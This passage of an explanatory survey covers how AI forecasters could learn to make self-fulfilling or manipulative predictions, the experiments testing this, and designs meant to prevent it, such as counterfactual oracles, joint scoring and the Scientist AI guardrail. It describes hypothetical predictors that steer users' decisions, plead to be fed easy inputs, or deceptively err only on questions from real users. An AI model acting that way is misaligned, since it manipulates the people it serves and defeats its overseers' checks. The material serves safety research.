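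**Fixed datasets.** In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls pre-training "postdiction" because the word the network has to guess already exists. He contrasts it with a traveller who boards a train at 8:00, predicts it will arrive before its scheduled time of 9:00, and gets there at 9:15. To learn from that prediction, the traveller would have to return to his 8:00 state of mind and ask what he should have thought then. Byrnes believes brains and language models rarely learn this way.

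A network could still affect its score on old text by tampering with the computer. For example, a program can sometimes change the contents of memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, which is called row-hammering. Byrnes argues that backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, gives some protection because it only follows the intended steps of the calculation. A network that happened to learn row-hammering would be as likely to lose it as to keep it, whereas training by trial and error would keep and improve it.

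**Repeated retraining** fits each new round of forecasts to what happened, without accounting for what would have happened after a different forecast. That is why it did not favour the better-scoring forecasts in the petrol and bank examples. Methods that aim for performative optimality do account for how the forecast changes the outcome.

Retraining can still distort a model's predictions. In an example from Byrnes, people secretly watch a system's share-price predictions. When it predicts a rise, they buy, and the price rises. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting against shares, and the price often rises anyway. The system is therefore often wrong about falls and rarely about rises, so it gradually stops predicting falls. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites a related finding by Adam and colleagues that a model raises more false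 alarms if people rely too heavily on its predictions and it later trains on those cases.

**Selection.** A developer might give several versions of a forecasting service to different customers and keep the most accurate. This rewards versions for influencing events, because only the total score matters. In the example with futures A and B, the version that always produces B has a loss of 0.5 and beats the 70/30 version, whose loss is 2.16. If the developer compared the versions on old events instead, none of them could improve its score through influence.

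Scoring forecasters on how much they improve on their rivals rewards them most for causing events that nobody expected, which is the incentive that worried the economist in Demski's story. If everybody else gives an event a probability of 0.1%, a forecaster who gives it 99% and makes it happen improves on their log loss by about 6.9 nats. If the others had said 50%, the improvement would be about 0.7 nats. Demski suspected that training might create a similar pressure among strategies competing inside one network, but said that he did not particularly trust his reasoning about it.

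**Reinforcement learning on resolved forecasts.** In the petrol example, the honest forecast of a 40% chance of a shortage had an expected squared error of 0.24, while announcing 0% had an expected squared error of 0.20. If a system announces each forecast half the time, reinforcement learning makes the 0% announcement more common because its error is lower. Ordinary gradient training would instead move the 0% forecast up towards 20%, because a shortage happens 20% of the time after that announcement.

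This incentive disappears if the questions had already been resolved before training, or if nobody saw the forecasts until the events were over.

Developers may not notice which kind of training they are doing. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Maxwell's post, described a team that lets a system forecast the future, waits for the results and then trains on them. The team might think of this as ordinary training on fixed data, but the system's forecasts can affect the data. The system's incentives depend on the update rule. Finnveden was confident that a rule that tries random changes until something works would lead the system to look for self-fulfilling forecasts. He found gradient descent harder to judge because it treats the data as constant.

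**Reinforcement learning on approval or task outcomes** usually makes the reward depend on how the output affects people or things. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A forecaster whose users rate its answers immediately would also get a higher reward for a reassuring forecast than for an accurate but unwelcome one, because the rating arrives before the event. If the reward is for a project's success, any forecast that helps the project raises the reward, whether or not it is accurate.

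### Experiments on selection and influence

Krueger and colleagues tested which learning algorithms act on an incentive to change their own data. For example, a news service that predicts which articles its readers will click could become more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. But an algorithm will not learn to do this if its training doesn't reflect how its choices affect who comes back. They call an incentive hidden when the algorithm doesn't learn to act on it, and they wanted to know which changes to training reveal it.

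In the simplest test, the learner has to guess two numbers at every step. Both vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner's guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Guessing just over 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the other number's variance from the expected error at the next step. A learner passes the test if it doesn't exploit this.

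Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary gradient descent with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Population-based training regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Both methods used the same loss function. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost always passed the test, but those trained with population-based training often failed. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failure more common.

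A second test used a prisoner's dilemma in which each learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the immediate reward and takes a full point off the next one. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect. Without population-based training, learners almost always defected, but with it, many cooperated.

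Some learners cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so looking further ahead cannot fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because a learner's current and past behavior are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so its current reward is higher.

They supported this with an algorithm that involved no selection between learners. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Because a learner usually repeats its last move, it mostly receives the reward for cooperating after cooperating, which is 0, or for defecting after defecting, which is −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, with nearly equal estimates for the two actions. This happened only under particular starting conditions that the researchers chose, and otherwise it always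 learned to defect. Even so, the result shows that setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

The third experiment simulated the news service, with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in that topic, and readers came back more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender was a small network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners. In the population-based version, they replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every 10 steps.

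Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner and made both the readership and its interests change faster. The readership typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders that had gone through selection changed their readers more than equally accurate ones that had not, but below 60% they changed them less. This suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could take advantage of their influence.

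Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner there benefits, so the first gains no advantage in selection. In the two small tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, although with 10 learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping didn't help in the news simulation, perhaps because the copies had diverged and needed different recommendations.

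These results are six years old and come from very small learners in environments that the researchers designed to reward influence. In the first test, a learner only had to push one number past a threshold. A real forecaster would have to come across forecasts that change events, and the benefit would have to be large enough for selection to distinguish it from luck. The experiments are good evidence that adding a selection step can change what a system learns even when its loss function stays the same, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

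### Whether a predictor could exploit its influence without a reward for it

A capable network might infer that people read its outputs and start using those outputs to influence the world, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

*Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) gives an example in which engineers ask a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", and then give it journal articles about whatever material it names. Its candidate answers are pyrite and hematite, and it has learned that articles about pyrite are confusing while articles about hematite are clear. If it chooses the answer that makes the whole text most plausible, including the articles to come, it may name hematite because those articles will be easier to predict.

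Interstice commented on Byrnes's post that the problem depends on how the system picks its answer. Suppose pyrite has a probability of 60% and hematite 40%, and that any of a thousand equally likely articles could follow pyrite but only ten could follow hematite. Each hematite article then has a probability of 4%, compared with 0.06% for each pyrite article. A system that outputs the most likely article will name hematite, but one that samples according to the probabilities will name pyrite 60% of the time. Byrnes accepted that choosing the most likely article was illogical, but thought that a system relying on rules of thumb might make the mistake anyway, as people do.

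In his other example, a system has to complete a sentence about a new European Union law, but instead writes that it is trapped in a computer and needs an input of zeros. If somebody complies, it will have an endless string of zeros to predict. interstice answered that the plea is a bad prediction, and that gradient descent penalizes it immediately without giving any credit for the easy predictions that follow.

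Byrnes agreed that gradient descent doesn't reward such pleas, but he still worried that they could be a side effect of habits it does reward. A good predictor looks for patterns everywhere, perhaps including in its own processing, and it predicts the next word by considering how the text might continue. A system with both habits might come to understand its own situation and then choose answers partly for their expected consequences.

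In his 2021 post, Byrnes was more optimistic. He argued that if a network does not yet choose outputs for their effects on the world, starting to do so a little would bring no benefit, so training would not push it in that direction. He acknowledged that this might not fully prevent the behavior. For example, some people who think we might be living in a simulation try to influence whoever is running it, although presumably nothing in their lives ever rewarded them for that.

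Hubinger, again appealing to simplicity, objected in the comments that training might find a network with aims of its own without ever rewarding those aims. Byrnes doubted this for pure predictors, because a network that cannot plan in the real world should be simpler than one that can and would predict existing data equally well. He recognized that this reply fails if any network that can model the world and search for good explanations can automatically plan too, and Hubinger confirmed that this was essentially his objection. The separate planning mechanisms that Hanna and Ameisen found in small models slightly support Byrnes's view.

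Maxwell calls a predictor "dualist" if it treats itself like any other object in its data. He argued that such a system would not consider the effects of its own forecast by default. He contrasts it with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued but realizes that publishing this opinion would lower the price, and so looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell's point is that this check is an additional step. A plain predictor turns data into a forecast, and the forecast can't be part of the data because it doesn't exist yet. If the predictor tried to work out its own next forecast in detail, it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, until it either never finished or fell back on a rough model of itself.

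Demski replied that a predictor could learn roughly what it tends to say, and so guess its next forecast well without simulating itself. He also saw no sharp line between searching for self-fulfilling forecasts and reaching them without searching. Suppose someone often asks the predictor what they are going to do, and tends to do what it says. Their behaviour becomes more regular, and the predictor learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that work best as suggestions. The person and the predictor together end up finding self-fulfilling predictions, even though the predictor isn't searching for them. If the predictor learns to anticipate this process, it may immediately make the predictions that the process would eventually produce.

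*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* reports that a commenter called Bunthut won the $100 Maxwell had offered to the first person who could clearly explain how a dualist predictor might go wrong. In Bunthut's example, the predictor has a rough belief that "the metal box on your desk", which is in fact the predictor itself, always makes the self-fulfilling prediction that leads to the most paperclips. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The predictor reasons that this depends on how carefully you protect them, which depends on what the box tells you. If the records seem unsafe, you will buy more paper and more paperclips, so the predictor expects the box to give the lowest probability that would be accurate if announced. The predictor therefore gives that probability, which is accurate and also confirms its belief about the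 box.

In his follow-up, Maxwell added that something like this can happen even if a predictor doesn't model itself. Suppose machine A has data showing that machine B has an excellent record and that an important official will soon ask B for advice. Machine A forecasts by revising a story about the future until all of it seems plausible. It will reject versions in which B is wrong, so it may keep adjusting B's advice and the official's decision until they agree, which makes B's advice self-fulfilling. Maxwell admitted that this might not always happen, because a change that makes one part of the story more plausible can make another part less so.

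These examples depend on different assumptions. The hematite answer comes from how people extract an answer from the model, so they can avoid it by sampling. The paperclip prediction requires the predictor to start with a strange belief, and training on old data gives it no obvious reason to adopt one. Taking its own influence into account wouldn't make a predictor an agent, since a forecaster has to consider how drivers will react to reach the correct petrol forecast of 40%. The risk comes when several forecasts would be correct and something inside the system other than accuracy determines which one it announces.

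### Tests on trained forecasters

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether language models trained as forecasters prefer self-fulfilling answers. In 2019, Byrnes set a closely related "homework problem", asking whether transformer language models make manipulative predictions, and under what conditions. Researchers could start with the test Hubinger and colleagues proposed, which tells a model either that people will follow its answer or that they will ignore it.

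A more direct experiment would train two copies of a base model on invented events whose chances depend on the announced probability by a known rule, such as the one for petrol. One copy would learn by gradient descent on the outcomes and the other by reinforcement learning on its scores. If the theory is right, the first should announce about 40% and the second should move towards 0%. The researchers could then give both copies new kinds of questions to see whether the second had learned a general habit of choosing forecasts based on their effects.

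For forecasts about real events, researchers would first need to know whether the forecasts change the outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test for yes-or-no predictions that works like a clinical trial. It assigns the predictions at random, so that they have nothing to do with the cases themselves, and then checks whether outcomes differ between cases that received a "yes" and cases that received a "no". For the simplest situation, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

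N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the outcome follows 30% of "no" predictions and 50% of "yes" predictions, each group needs about 46 cases. If the rates are 40% and 42%, each needs about 4,600. At these sizes, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so a tester who wanted to detect it reliably would need more.

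The test is hard to use where it matters most, since few hospitals would give doctors random predictions about which patients will die. It also assumes that predictions affect every kind of case in the same way. If a "yes" made the outcome more likely for half the cases and less likely by the same amount for the other half, the effects would cancel and the test would show no effect.

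## Predictor designs meant to remove the incentive to influence

Researchers have tried to remove a predictor's incentive to influence events by changing which answers count towards its score, what people ask it, how training uses the results, or what form its answers take. Much of this work uses the term "oracle" for an AI system that only answers questions.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

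Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expected most oracles to seek more control over the world by manipulating their users, and thought that highly intelligent ones might succeed. Their counterfactual oracle chooses each answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Somebody asks a question, and the oracle writes an answer that nobody can see yet.
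2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose it does so one time in twenty, and the oracle cannot tell when.
3. If the device erases the answer, no person ever reads it. A program scores it automatically once the event is over.
4. If the device lets the answer through, people read it and act on it, and the oracle gets the same score whatever happens.

Suppose, in the petrol example, that the chance of a shortage is 20% if drivers hear no forecast. Under squared error, an oracle that announces p has an expected penalty of

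0.05 × [0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p²]

which is lowest at p = 0.2. The reaction function does not appear, because drivers never hear the answers that count. Announcing 0% to calm them would only worsen the oracle's score on the occasions when the device erases the answer.

This protection holds even under reinforcement learning or selection among competing models, because the answers that people read earn no extra reward. However, the oracle must be myopic about its score. If it cared about its total score over many questions, it could use an answer that people read this month to make next month's events easier to predict.

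Counterfactual oracles suit warnings particularly well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that anyone who asks an oracle about future dangers hopes people will act on the answer and make it false. In the earlier example, the government closes schools whenever the announced chance of an epidemic is 50% or higher, so no announcement can be correct. A counterfactual oracle would forecast 80%, the chance if nobody hears a forecast and schools stay open. The government would then close them, and the epidemic would probably not happen.

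Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world. It assumes that people never learn the answer, but people who ask a question know they will read it. After the oracle announces a 20% chance of a shortage, drivers react and the real chance becomes 30%. Heitzig's founder has a 40% chance of success if she hears no forecast, and in his numerical version of the story, hearing "40%" lowers it to about 31%.

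Whether this matters depends on the question. The founder wants to know what will happen, but the oracle's number stops being true when she reads it. The government wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, and the oracle predicts that. Users would have to remember that the oracle can only answer the government's kind of question.

Erasing answers also has practical drawbacks. A hospital using this design would have to discard one warning in twenty, and the events that followed would be unaffected by the warning only if no other copy of the oracle had given somebody the same one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model that the machine uses for planning. Every real user then gets an answer, but developers no longer collect outcomes from cases in which nobody heard the forecast, so they cannot use those outcomes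 to correct the model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers can carry only a limited amount of information. An oracle that must choose from a list of eight answers can send only three bits, far too few for a persuasive speech. But even a single number can be self-fulfilling, as the bank forecast was, so short answers protect users better from persuasion than from a biased choice among fixed points.

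### Paying forecasters for beating their rivals

If a forecast changes events only because somebody acts on it, people can ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. A government could ask how likely an epidemic is if schools close and how likely it is if they stay open. Once the action is settled, announcing the forecast has no further effect. Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this is not enough, because the forecaster can still influence which action people take.

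Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecaster that makes one forecast and maximizes its expected score will announce exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care. Patients then die at the higher rate, but the forecast is only 20 points from the resulting 90% risk, while any higher forecast would be more than 50 points from the resulting 20%.

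Now suppose the hospital asks for both forecasts. If the forecaster honestly reports a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it, the hospital treats the patient, and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.50 nats. If the forecaster instead claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it. The forecaster's expected loss is then only 0.33 nats, because it is scored on its accurate forecast for untreated patients and its false claim about treatment is never tested.

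As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can solve this problem for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. An asymmetric rule could give the forecaster a higher score when patients survive, but in general its designers would have to state how good every possible outcome is, which is very hard.

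Hudson's solution needs at least two forecasters. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

S(i) = s(i) − average of s(j) over the other forecasters j

With two forecasters, an ordinary proper scoring rule scores each one's forecast of what would happen under the action the decision-maker actually took. Each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the other's. An action that makes events easier to predict raises both scores, so neither forecaster gains by steering the decision-maker towards it.

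In the hospital example, suppose forecasters A and B both falsely claim that 95% of treated patients would die. The hospital withholds treatment, both forecasters are right about untreated patients, and each receives zero. B can do better by giving the honest forecast of 20%. Under Hudson's decision rule, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, so it now treats the patient, and both forecasters are scored on what they said about treatment. A's expected log score is −2.41 and B's is −0.50, so B gains 1.91 and A loses the same amount. The shared lie is unstable because either forecaster can gain by abandoning it.

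Hudson's main theorem shows that with two or more forecasters, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own reports. It also shows that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities. The theorem assumes that she has consistent preferences and follows the decision rule, and that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Hudson also proved that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones of this form can achieve this, so incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to appear by accident.

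The assumption about shared knowledge is important. Suppose B wrongly believes that only 15% of untreated patients would die, while A knows that the figure is 90%. Both know that 20% of treated patients die. The hospital believes B's favourable forecast and withholds treatment. A then beats B by about 1.4 nats, so A benefits from the mistake and has no reason to prevent it. Hudson lists weakening this assumption as an open theoretical problem.

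Forecasts about actions that nobody takes are also less reliable. A forecaster that exaggerates the danger of leaving patients untreated is not penalized if the hospital treats them. To keep these forecasts honest, a decision-maker can occasionally choose an action at random. Hudson shows that, under some conditions on how the choice is randomized, the decision-maker can limit it to actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth, so she never has to try a disastrous one.

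A broadly described action also leaves room for influence. If the action is "close the schools", a forecast could still affect how long they stay closed. Describing actions in more detail solves this but produces very long lists. Hudson proved that the decision-maker can search such a list by repeatedly halving it and asking which half to keep, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand actions.

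Hudson tested joint scoring on neural networks in an invented environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a simulated decision-maker chose actions based on the networks' forecasts. Hudson let the training gradient run through each forecast's effect on the decision, so that ordinary training would reward manipulation. Networks trained without joint scoring became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because they had steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With joint scoring, accuracy across all actions was higher and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

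Joint scoring can be done with a single network. In one version of the experiment, a network's forecast was scored against a frozen copy of itself. The two scores were always equal, so changing the decision gave the network no advantage, but a more accurate forecast would still have scored better than the copy. In another version, Hudson obtained two slightly different forecasts from one network by randomly switching off some of its units.

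Hudson also tried to retrain networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than simply removing the reward for it. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward. These results show that the rule can work when the forecasters are small and stand to gain from manipulation. They don't show how it would work with large models and real decisions, and Hudson names more complex environments and real data as the next step.

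### Training a predictor that has no stake in events

Counterfactual oracles and joint scoring set up the scoring so that a forecaster seeking a high score gains nothing by influencing people. The Scientist AI programme tries to produce a predictor that has no such goal. It is led by Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the research organisation LawZero. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes the problem to training assistants to please people, which teaches them to "care" about the effects of their outputs and leads to flattery and unintended goals. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* compares the alternative to the laws of physics, which make an apple fall the same way no matter who is sleeping under the tree.

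Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system with two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses them to answer questions. They wanted it to help scientists and to check the actions of more dangerous AI agents. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggested having the system make predictions about a simulated world where it does not exist or has no effect. A second copy of the system could withhold answers that would have unacceptable effects, such as swaying an election. Heitzig's objection to counterfactual oracles applies to the simulated world too.

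In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave the programme a formal argument and a different treatment of influence. They worry that a network that learns to continue human text also learns to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. They would therefore first rewrite every training document so that most sentences become records that somebody said something, a step they call contextualization. For example, a flat-earth website's statement that the Earth accelerates upwards becomes a record that the site made this claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

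The predictor must then explain why people said what they did. Whenever the data contain a claim, a component called the Explainer has to consider the possibility that people made the claim because it is true. Suppose the predictor gives a drug a 10% chance of working, and a medical journal has a 90% chance of reporting that the drug works if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. One such report raises the probability that the drug works to 25%. An advertisement that the manufacturer would publish in either case leaves it at 10%. A base model that completes the advertisement should write that the drug works, because that is what advertisements say. The Scientist AI predictor should instead separate the chance that somebody makes the claim from the chance that the claim is true.

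Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian predictor with a broad set of theories would give after seeing all the data. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if it approximates these probabilities without regard to the effects of reporting them. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance because the data are limited.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no reward, penalty, ranking or selection may depend on what the predictor's answers brought about, or would bring about if people used them. This rules out reinforcement learning on user approval or resolved forecasts, and choosing between saved versions of a model by their accuracy after release. Training on a fixed dataset is still allowed, and developers may add later outcomes to the dataset for a future model as ordinary records. Such repeated retraining can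 let forecasts drift, but if the records include the forecast people had heard, they would help the next model separate the forecast's effect from other causes.

Bengio and colleagues make the idea precise by requiring training to treat certain equally likely futures alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward step comes true if the system announces it. A predictor could steer the number towards 5 by announcing 75% when the number is at 3 and 25% when it is at 7. But the symmetry between up and down requires its forecast of an upward step at 3 to equal its forecast of a downward step at −3. A predictor that announces 75% at 3 would therefore have to announce a 25% chance of an upward step at −3, which pushes the number away from 5.

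Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with this symmetry could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They also accept that a partly trained network will make lopsided errors, so they require symmetry of the training process, not of every network it produces. They concede that this symmetry would be hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

### How the system chooses what to announce

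Even a predictor that is never rewarded for influence has to answer questions about events that its answers affect. The 2026 design treats each announcement as an intervention, meaning an action that the system takes on the world from outside. The predictor has to estimate how likely a shortage would be if the system announced 0%, 40% or any other figure, and these estimates make up the reaction function. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a fixed point. In the petrol example, the scaffold would announce 40%.

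If there are several fixed points, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. For the founder, the choice between 10% and 90% would then depend on a written rule instead of the network's weights. The rule would still determine her future, but people could read it and argue about it.

If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can choose the announcement closest to being one. In the school example, that is a figure just under 50%, which keeps the schools open and makes the real chance 80%, a gap of about 30 points. Announcing exactly 50% closes the schools and cuts the real chance to 10%, a gap of 40 points. The most nearly consistent forecast is therefore a bad one to publish, and the developers would need a separate safety criterion to rule it out.

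The scaffold also includes a guardrail. Designers specify a harmful event, and the predictor estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of that event compared with withholding it. If withholding leaves a 1% chance of harm and releasing raises it to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.7. The system withholds the answer if the rise reaches a preset limit. This assumes that withholding is safe, which it would not be in the school example, where it leaves the schools open.

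### The bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a bad predictor could approve its own bad answers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a limit that the designers set for the whole period of use. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training has produced such a predictor at any given step:

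probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell describes networks before training. If we sort all the networks that random initialization could produce into narrow bands by loss, the networks in each band are about equally far from the ideal forecaster overall but make errors on different questions. Some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.

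Training makes some networks more likely than others, even among those with the same loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the chance of a dangerous predictor, which is the average over all bands, is also at most C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were a thousand, that chance would be at most one in a billion.

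The hard part is showing that the two quantities are small. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 safety-critical moments in each user's conversations. To allow this harm, the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1% of the networks in a band made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

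They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But real networks make correlated mistakes. If one network in a thousand had a blind spot for slow psychological influence, it would misjudge most of the 10,000 moments for the same reason, and the fraction of dangerous networks would be closer to one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues recognize that dangerous networks may not be rare if the changes that cause harmful errors in a network hardly affect its loss.

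The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Such training doesn't depend on whether a network causes harm, so it could favour dangerous networks only if they happened to share some feature that does affect training, such as the size of their gradients. C_bad compares only networks with the same loss, so it isn't necessarily large just because training finds networks that predict well, which are extremely rare among random networks.

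Deceptive alignment is a more serious worry. If gradient descent found deceptive networks more easily than honest ones that predict equally well, C_bad could be large even though the training signal never depended on consequences. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimizer would have to reveal its goal in the Explainer's written reasoning or keep making coordinated errors on safety questions, which would raise its loss.

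The strength of that reply depends on how broad the training questions are. The researchers require training to give substantial weight to safety questions, including every kind of question whose answer could affect the chance of harm. A real training run can sample only some of these, and a network that erred only on questions it recognized as coming from real users might receive little or no penalty.

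Neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also suggest checking how well gradients and other features that training responds to predict which networks are dangerous. Accurate predictions would suggest that C_bad is large.

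Readers who doubt the claim about C_bad can use a weaker result from the same paper. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the ideal posterior, so the system should become as safe as one that uses the ideal posterior with the same guardrail. This result does not cover the imperfect networks produced earlier in training, and it still requires the ideal system to be safe.

### What the Scientist AI argument leaves open

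Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. A program would have to decide which sentences in an enormous body of text report measurements and which only report claims, and a single table in a scientific paper can contain both. Their 2026 paper includes no experiments on a trained predictor. The design does not start from an existing language model, although they say that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could give early evidence about safety and accuracy.

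They also concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which the Explainer would not reveal. An inner optimizer might produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The theorem is meant to make this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

Small risks can also accumulate, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. If each of a thousand answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by only 0.01, and the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which turns a chance of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that even an ideal predictor behind the guardrail stays within the overall limit. They leave to future work how developers should divide the permitted risk among individual answers.

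The theorem also does not cover agents built on top of the predictor. Developers can give the scaffold tools, or use the predictor to approve a separate AI agent's actions. The whole system may then pursue goals even if the predictor has none. The guarantee also excludes deliberate misuse, interactions among predictors, and hazards that the data do not reveal.

Critics of the programme doubt that a predictor can avoid acquiring something like goals. raymond d, commenting on the 2025 proposal, thinks that a sufficiently powerful system will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that the equivalent of persistent goals can emerge wherever its model of the world doesn't match reality. This can happen without a hidden goal or an inaccurate forecast. Bunthut's predictor, with its strange belief about "the metal box on your desk", is an example.

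The 2026 design partly addresses this criticism. It explicitly models its own announcements, and when the scaffold queries the predictor about what would follow from each possible announcement, the predictor's belief about what the box usually announces no longer affects the answer. That belief could still distort forecasts that depend on what the box later announces to other people.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* goes further and predicts that the design will suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also doubts that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. That objection is weaker against the 2026 version, whose predictor has to model the effects of its own outputs.

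### Reporting a range so that the oracle has nothing to choose

Heitzig does not try to stop forecasts from influencing people, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them. The set of probabilities that his oracle reports in place of a single number, C, must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C}

where f(C′) is the real probability of the event after people adopt C′ as the answer. Whichever part of the answer people settle on, including no part at all, the real probability that results must be in the set, and the set must contain nothing else. Several sets may meet this condition. Heitzig proves that one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle always reports that one. The rule does not mention which outcomes are good or whether high or low probabilities are preferable, so the oracle has no decision to make.

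The petrol example shows how the set grows. If drivers hear nothing, the chance of a shortage is 20%, so 20% must be in the set. Somebody might act on a prediction of 20%, which would raise the real chance to 30%, so 30% must be in the set too. The set keeps gaining values that approach 40%, in the same steps as repeated retraining. If the oracle has to report an unbroken interval, it reports a chance of between 20% and 40%.

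Heitzig proves that the answer runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated announcements would reach from there, provided that people's reactions meet two conditions. First, the reaction to a single number must be continuous and must never fall as the number rises. The navigation service breaks this condition, because drivers crowd onto roads it announces as clear. Second, announcing a range must never provoke a reaction outside the range of reactions to the numbers in it. This condition would fail if drivers found a vague forecast more alarming than any single number in it.

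Users get a less precise forecast. A driver who would fill up at a 35% risk can't tell from "20% to 40%" whether to do so. The range is this wide even if the oracle knows exactly how drivers react. Under Heitzig's conditions, the real chance after the announcement would be between 30% and 40%, but the range extends down to 20% because the answer must also cover people who ignore the forecast.

Users may also never hear about some futures that a different answer would have made possible. If the founder's baseline is 40% and people react as the theorem requires, the oracle reports a range from 10% to 40%. She does not learn that a prediction of 90% would also have come true if announced. If her baseline were 85%, the range would be 85% to 90%. The range depends on her baseline rather than on any choice by the oracle, so a founder with poor initial prospects hears only the discouraging predictions.

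Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling probability. The founder would hear that her chance of success is between 10% and 90%, which treats all the possibilities alike but is almost no help. In his numerical example, in which uncertainty pulls people back towards the baseline, hearing this leaves her with a 41% chance. Heitzig calls the choice between versions a real modelling decision for designers.

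He also suggests using the rule inside the Scientist AI scaffold, where it could replace human judgement about which fixed point to announce. The rule doesn't fit the scaffold exactly, because the scaffold releases one number and his oracle releases a set. A set could help the guardrail more directly, since the system could release the answer if the whole range of estimated harm were below the limit and pass the decision to a person if the range straddled it.

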